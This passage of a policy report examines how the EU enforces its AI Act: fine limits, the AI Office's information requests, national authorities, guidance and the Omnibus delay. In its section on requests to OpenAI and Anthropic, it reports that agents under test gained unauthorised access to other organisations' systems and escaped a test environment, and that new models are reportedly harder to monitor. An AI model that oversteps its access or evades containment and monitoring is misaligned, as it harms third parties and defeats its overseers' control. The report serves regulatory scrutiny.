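| Status | In force since 10 August 2026 | Consultation ended on 9 November; adoption planned for late 2026 |
| Time limit for a fine | Five years, or up to ten if the Commission takes investigative steps | The same |
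| Access to unredacted evidence | Only for named outside advisers | Only for outside advisers |

The time limit starts when the breach ends. If a provider stopped breaking the Act on 1 October 2026, the Commission would normally have until 1 October 2031 to fine it. A formal request for information in September 2031 would start a new five-year period, but the Commission would still have to impose any fine by 1 October 2036. Only a court case over the Commission's decision could extend that deadline.

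The restriction to outside advisers protects business secrets, since the file may contain competitors' documents. The provider itself receives redacted versions of the documents cited in the preliminary findings, and neither it nor its advisers see anything before those findings arrive. The provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may therefore be unable to check some of the technical evidence against it.

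### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Virkkunen confirmed the requests two days later in an interview with Euractiv. According to its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, one set of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set, about copyright and training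 data, went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Euractiv counted more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone. A Commission spokesman gave the same figure for all the requests, which went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Both counts can be correct if most of the companies that received security questions also received the copyright ones.

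The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The drawback is that Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers for misleading answers to formal requests, but not for misleading remarks in informal talks. A company that talks to the Office voluntarily may therefore run less legal risk than one that received a formal request.

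The word "simple" in the title seems to reflect a cautious approach. Euractiv reported that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public. The officials left open whether the Commission would follow up formally.

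dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

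Virkkunen was less specific in public. On 9 October, at a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents, she told members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October she again named no companies. The Commission has since confirmed, in its account of the Panel's second regular meeting, that it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It has not announced formal proceedings against either company. The July regulation requires such proceedings before a fine but not before a request for information.

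The Commission asked the two companies for more details in November. According to Uuk's summary, a spokesperson said the new questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 order or a fine. The Commission could have started an evaluation without announcing it. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen, but nobody has described those tests as an evaluation under the Act.

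### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The incidents also raised a legal question, because the Act largely exempts what a company does with a model before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the definition of a GPAI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Constantin reported that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

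The Commission's best counterargument is Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Under the Act's preamble, a provider should also report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". If the exemption covered everything before release, it would be hard to see why the legislators mentioned development.

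A narrower reading could reconcile the provisions. A provider's duties would begin when it places a model on the market, but its risk assessment would then have to cover what went wrong during development. On this reading, the Commission can ask about a model's escape from a test once the model is on the market, and can act if the provider's safeguards are still inadequate. It would struggle to fine the provider for the escape itself, or to act over a model that the provider never released or used in its services.

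Two details could help the Commission. Under its guidelines, a version under test may count as part of a model already on the market if both come from the same pre-training run. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent accidentally escaping a closed test.

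No court has ruled on the question. The Commission has a much stronger case for asking questions than for imposing a fine. A company that refused to answer, arguing that the Act did not apply, would force a decision, but if it lost, it could be fined for refusing.

### Incident reports, complaints and whistleblowers

The same dispute affects incident reporting. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. For other kinds of serious incident, the deadline ranges from two to fifteen days.

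On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident involving its agents, which the company had publicly acknowledged two days earlier. According to Cornelißen, The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived, but said incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported on time. They would also need to know whether the event was a serious incident, which under the Act requires harm such as injury, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

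The AI Office does not have to rely only on what providers report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three confidential channels that the Office opened when enforcement began:

- People who work with providers of AI systems or GPAI models can report possible violations through a whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build systems on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the company before closing them without a fine.
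- Any person or organisation can use a complaint tool for AI systems that the Office supervises.

The complaint tool does not cover models as such. A newspaper that suspects a developer of ignoring its copyright notice has no equivalent channel, although it can write to the Office or use the complaints procedure that signatories of the Code must offer. The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable of the three for safety problems, because employees can know about an incident or a skipped test that customers would not notice. The Commission has not published how many reports it has received.

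### Is the Commission moving too slowly?

Members of Parliament have criticised the pace of enforcement. Voss's complaint about slow working methods, which Uuk summarised, is awkward for Commission President von der Leyen because Voss belongs to her political family. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara lead a parliamentary group that monitors the Act. Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, negotiated the law alongside Tudorache. The group can question the Commission and publicise its failings, but Parliament has no vote on individual cases.

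The most concrete demand came in an open letter of November 2026, which urged the EU's heads of government to ensure that the Commission follows its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the letter with the support of two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell.

The Commission's public replies have mostly addressed whether its powers are sufficient. Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Virkkunen called the rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). These statements do not answer Voss's complaint, which was about how the Commission works. The letter also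 accepts that the powers exist and calls on the Commission to use them.

Four months of requests is not especially slow for EU enforcement. Christoph noted that under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first proceedings within months of the rules taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year. It issued its first fine under that law, against the social network X, in December 2025, more than two years after the duties began to apply. Most providers also need time to answer before the Commission can decide whether it has a case.

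That precedent is less reassuring for advanced models, because developers replace them every few months. A two-year case would probably end with a decision about a model that nobody still uses. But the Commission can act before it reaches the stage of a fine. It can evaluate a model as soon as the provider's answers prove insufficient. By mid-October, it had already judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily to be insufficient.

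## How does the unit get 27 countries to apply the same law?

Unit A2 is supposed to make the AI Act apply uniformly, but it cannot give orders to the national authorities that supervise most AI systems. The Commission can issue guidance to align them, keep in regular contact with them on the AI Board, and decide some disputes between them. Much of this uniformity was supposed to come from European technical standards, but most are unfinished.

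### Why uniform enforcement is hard

Every member state had to designate two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market and can fine companies. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale. A state with several market surveillance authorities must name one as its single point of contact.

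Most states missed the deadline. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's list had only eight contact points by March 2026. The list, on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, marked three of the eight as provisional. It also omitted Denmark, Finland and Hungary, which had already designated authorities.

The Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both kinds of authority as of 17 June 2026, and 12 that had partly done so or had plans pending. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither. In July, Germany's upper house cleared a law that puts the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*. That should bring the number of states with both kinds of authority to ten.

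A country can name its authorities and still have gaps in supervision. Denmark's 2025 law named three market surveillance authorities, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country still had no national supervisor. Both could be true if the law did not cover the transparency rules that had taken effect four days before the report.

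Countries also chose different kinds of authorities. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, while Finland spread the work across existing regulators. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency and Hungary a government minister, although the Act requires authorities to be independent and impartial. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* bases its much larger number on the list of bodies that states had notified to the Commission. That list probably includes many existing product-safety offices that have done little AI work so far.

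Under the "one-stop shop" in EU data protection law, the authority in a company's home country leads cross-border cases. The AI Act has no equivalent for most systems, so a hiring tool sold in ten countries can face ten authorities. Marcelin reported researchers' concerns that this could lead to uneven enforcement. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules.

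### How the Commission coordinates national authorities

The market surveillance authorities meet under the AI Board. At the Board's November 2026 meeting, member states compared their experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices, according to Uuk. The authorities must also report to the Commission every year and can propose joint investigations with it.

The Commission has more power when authorities disagree. Under Articles 79 and 81 of the Act, an authority that restricts a dangerous or non-compliant system must inform the Commission and the other member states. They normally have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the other authorities must restrict the system too. If someone does, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, normally within six months. This procedure can overturn an unjustified restriction,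 but it does not help when an authority never opens a case. The Commission can also start infringement proceedings against a state that has not appointed an authority.

Ireland, for example, designated about 15 existing authorities under the Act in September 2025, when Euronews reported that few member states were fully ready. In July 2026 a new law created the AI Office of Ireland to coordinate those authorities, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The office is the contact point for the Commission and the public, gives the other regulators access to technical expertise, and supports joint investigations.

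The sectoral regulators keep the enforcement powers. They first send a company a notice to comply, can then prohibit or seize a system, and can finally seek fines or prosecution, with independent adjudication and court oversight. The law also lets the central bank and the consumer protection authority impose sanctions under the AI Act. A regulator that knows banking would therefore probably handle a bank's credit-scoring system, with help on the technology from the new office.

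Like the Commission, the Irish office must also promote the adoption of AI. Six days after the president signed the Irish law, the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act. The Irish law therefore needed revising, and the government planned further legislation for the autumn.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises itself

The Omnibus reduces the coordination problem by taking some systems away from national authorities. The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for two groups:

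- systems built on a GPAI model when the same company, or another company in its group, developed both
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one.

The original Act already let the Office supervise systems whose provider had also built the model, but it did not make that power exclusive. National authorities keep responsibility for some of these systems, including those related to products under EU safety law, such as medical devices; safety components of critical infrastructure; and certain systems used in law enforcement, border control, the courts and finance.

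The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that the EU's own institutions use.

The Office supervises the provider of a system, but supervises the system's users only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. If a newspaper publishes a deepfake made with Google's image generator, the AI Office checks whether Google marked the image in machine-readable form, and a national authority checks whether the newspaper labelled it. The Office and the national authorities therefore still have to work together. A national authority can ask the Office to look into a suspected breach, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The Office must also notify a country's authority before it bans a system from that country's market.

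### Guidance on banned and high-risk systems

Guidance can prevent some disagreements. The guidelines on prohibited practices came out on 4 February 2025, according to the law firm Arendt, two days after the first eight bans took effect. One of those bans covers emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, this ban applies to a call centre system that analyses employees' voices for signs of anger. It doesn't apply if the system analyses only customers, because the ban protects people at work or in education. Analysing customers is still a high-risk use, and the company has to tell them about it.

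The 2025 guidelines predate a ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual and intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Apps designed for this purpose are clearly illegal. A general image generator is also illegal if users can easily and repeatedly produce such images and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Authorities could disagree about which safeguards are reasonable, and the guidelines do not address this.

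The guidelines on high-risk classification, which interpret Article 6, were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on how to comply would follow. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

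The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that an AI system can be classified as high-risk either through a regulated product that needs a third-party safety assessment or through a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act.

Software that ranks job applicants' CVs is high-risk under Annex III, but a tool that only finds duplicate applications normally is not. Article 6 exempts narrow procedural tasks, and the Act's preamble lists detecting duplicate applications as an example. The exemption does not apply if the tool profiles people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but has to document the decision and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

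The final guidelines also have to reflect a change to the product route. Under the Omnibus, a component used only for convenience or quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Companies and authorities could easily disagree about that exception. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines even though they are not binding.

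The rest of the guidance and support is at very different stages:

| Document or tool | Date | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on the definition of an AI system | February 2025 | Published | Show which software the Act covers |
| AI literacy examples and recommendations | Required since July 2026 | No deadline in the Act | Help employers train staff who work with AI |
| Code of Practice on AI-generated content | 10 June 2026 | Endorsed on 8 July; over 180 signatories by August | Explain how to mark and label content |
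| Regulatory sandboxes | Due 2 August 2027 | At least one required per country; the AI Office may add one for the EU | Let companies test systems under supervision |
| Guidelines on serious incidents involving high-risk systems | September 2025 | Published as a draft | Explain what to report to national authorities |
| Guidelines on overlap with the GDPR | Announced in 2025 | Planned with the EU's data protection board | Reconcile the Act with data protection law |
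| Guidelines on overlap with product law | Due 1 August 2027 | Required by the Omnibus | Let manufacturers combine their safety procedures |
| Fundamental rights assessment template | November 2026 | Draft; feedback until 15 January 2027 | Help users of some high-risk systems assess the effects on people |
| AI Pact | First pledges in September 2024 | Voluntary | Encourage companies to comply early |
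| AI Act Service Desk | October 2025 | In operation | Answer questions about the Act |

The assessment template could help the 27 countries apply the law uniformly. Users of the systems concerned will have to send their results to a market surveillance authority, so every country will receive the same kind of information in the same form.

### How the timetable slipped

Harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure and document it. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. The two bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament.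 The others were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for GPAI models.

Companies used the missing standards to argue for a pause. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for high-risk systems and GPAI models. Regnier said for the Commission that there would be no pause or grace period. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

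In the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. They would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The final text makes those two deadlines the fixed starting dates.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators failed to reach an expected agreement in late April because they disagreed about products covered by EU safety law, Mondaq reported. They reached a deal on 7 May. The final text moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July,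 according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

| Rule or task | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of GPAI model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Designation of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
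| Transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks from systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
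| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus did not change the review dates in Article 112. The Commission must report on the Act's supervision system by 2 August 2028 and on the whole Act a year later, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. The first report is now due on the day the product rules start and only eight months after the Annex III rules start, so it will contain little evidence on how well national authorities enforce the high-risk rules.

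### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay rests on practical problems that few dispute. In August 2026, providers of high-risk systems would have had to comply without any harmonised standards or final classification guidelines, and in many countries without a designated authority. Large companies could have paid lawyers to interpret the requirements, but smaller ones would have struggled. National authorities would also have had to interpret the law separately, and their early decisions could have diverged.

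Civil society groups objected that the delay left people without protection in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and feared that it would lead to more delays. The delay rewards the governments and standardisation bodies that missed their deadlines and penalises companies that prepared on time.

The extra 16 months also increase the number of systems exempt from the high-risk duties. These duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. The Omnibus makes clear that later copies of the same model can also stay on the market without complying. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

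Some delay was probably unavoidable once the standards were late. But legislators could have limited the exemption for existing systems, for example by giving private users a final deadline, as they did for public authorities. The fixed dates improve on the Commission's proposal because companies can plan for them. They also mean the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready, unless the EU changes the law again.

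### Did pressure from Washington change the Act?

The US government opposed European AI regulation throughout this period. Vice-President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation of AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In August, President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American companies.

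US pressure continued after the Omnibus proposal. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December, the US trade representative threatened measures against European service companies and named Mistral among them. Most of these threats concerned digital rules in general, especially those on platforms and competition. According to Uuk, the US government also resisted international AI rules in 2026. But Virkkunen said the EU would keep seeking an agreement and enforcing its own law.

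The EU's changes match these demands poorly. It published the Code of Practice three months after the American letter, and the duties of GPAI providers and the Commission's enforcement powers started on time. Those rules affect the largest American developers most directly. The Omnibus even gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of many of their chatbots. The EU mainly delayed the high-risk rules, for which standards were missing and European companies had asked for a pause. That delay benefits all providers of high-risk systems, including American ones.

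The best evidence of American influence is a November 2025 Financial Times report in which a senior EU official said the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. This shows that the two sides discussed changes, but not that the Commission made any in return for lower tariffs. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the law, but the public evidence does not establish that it caused the delay, which the missing standards and the European campaign are enough to explain.
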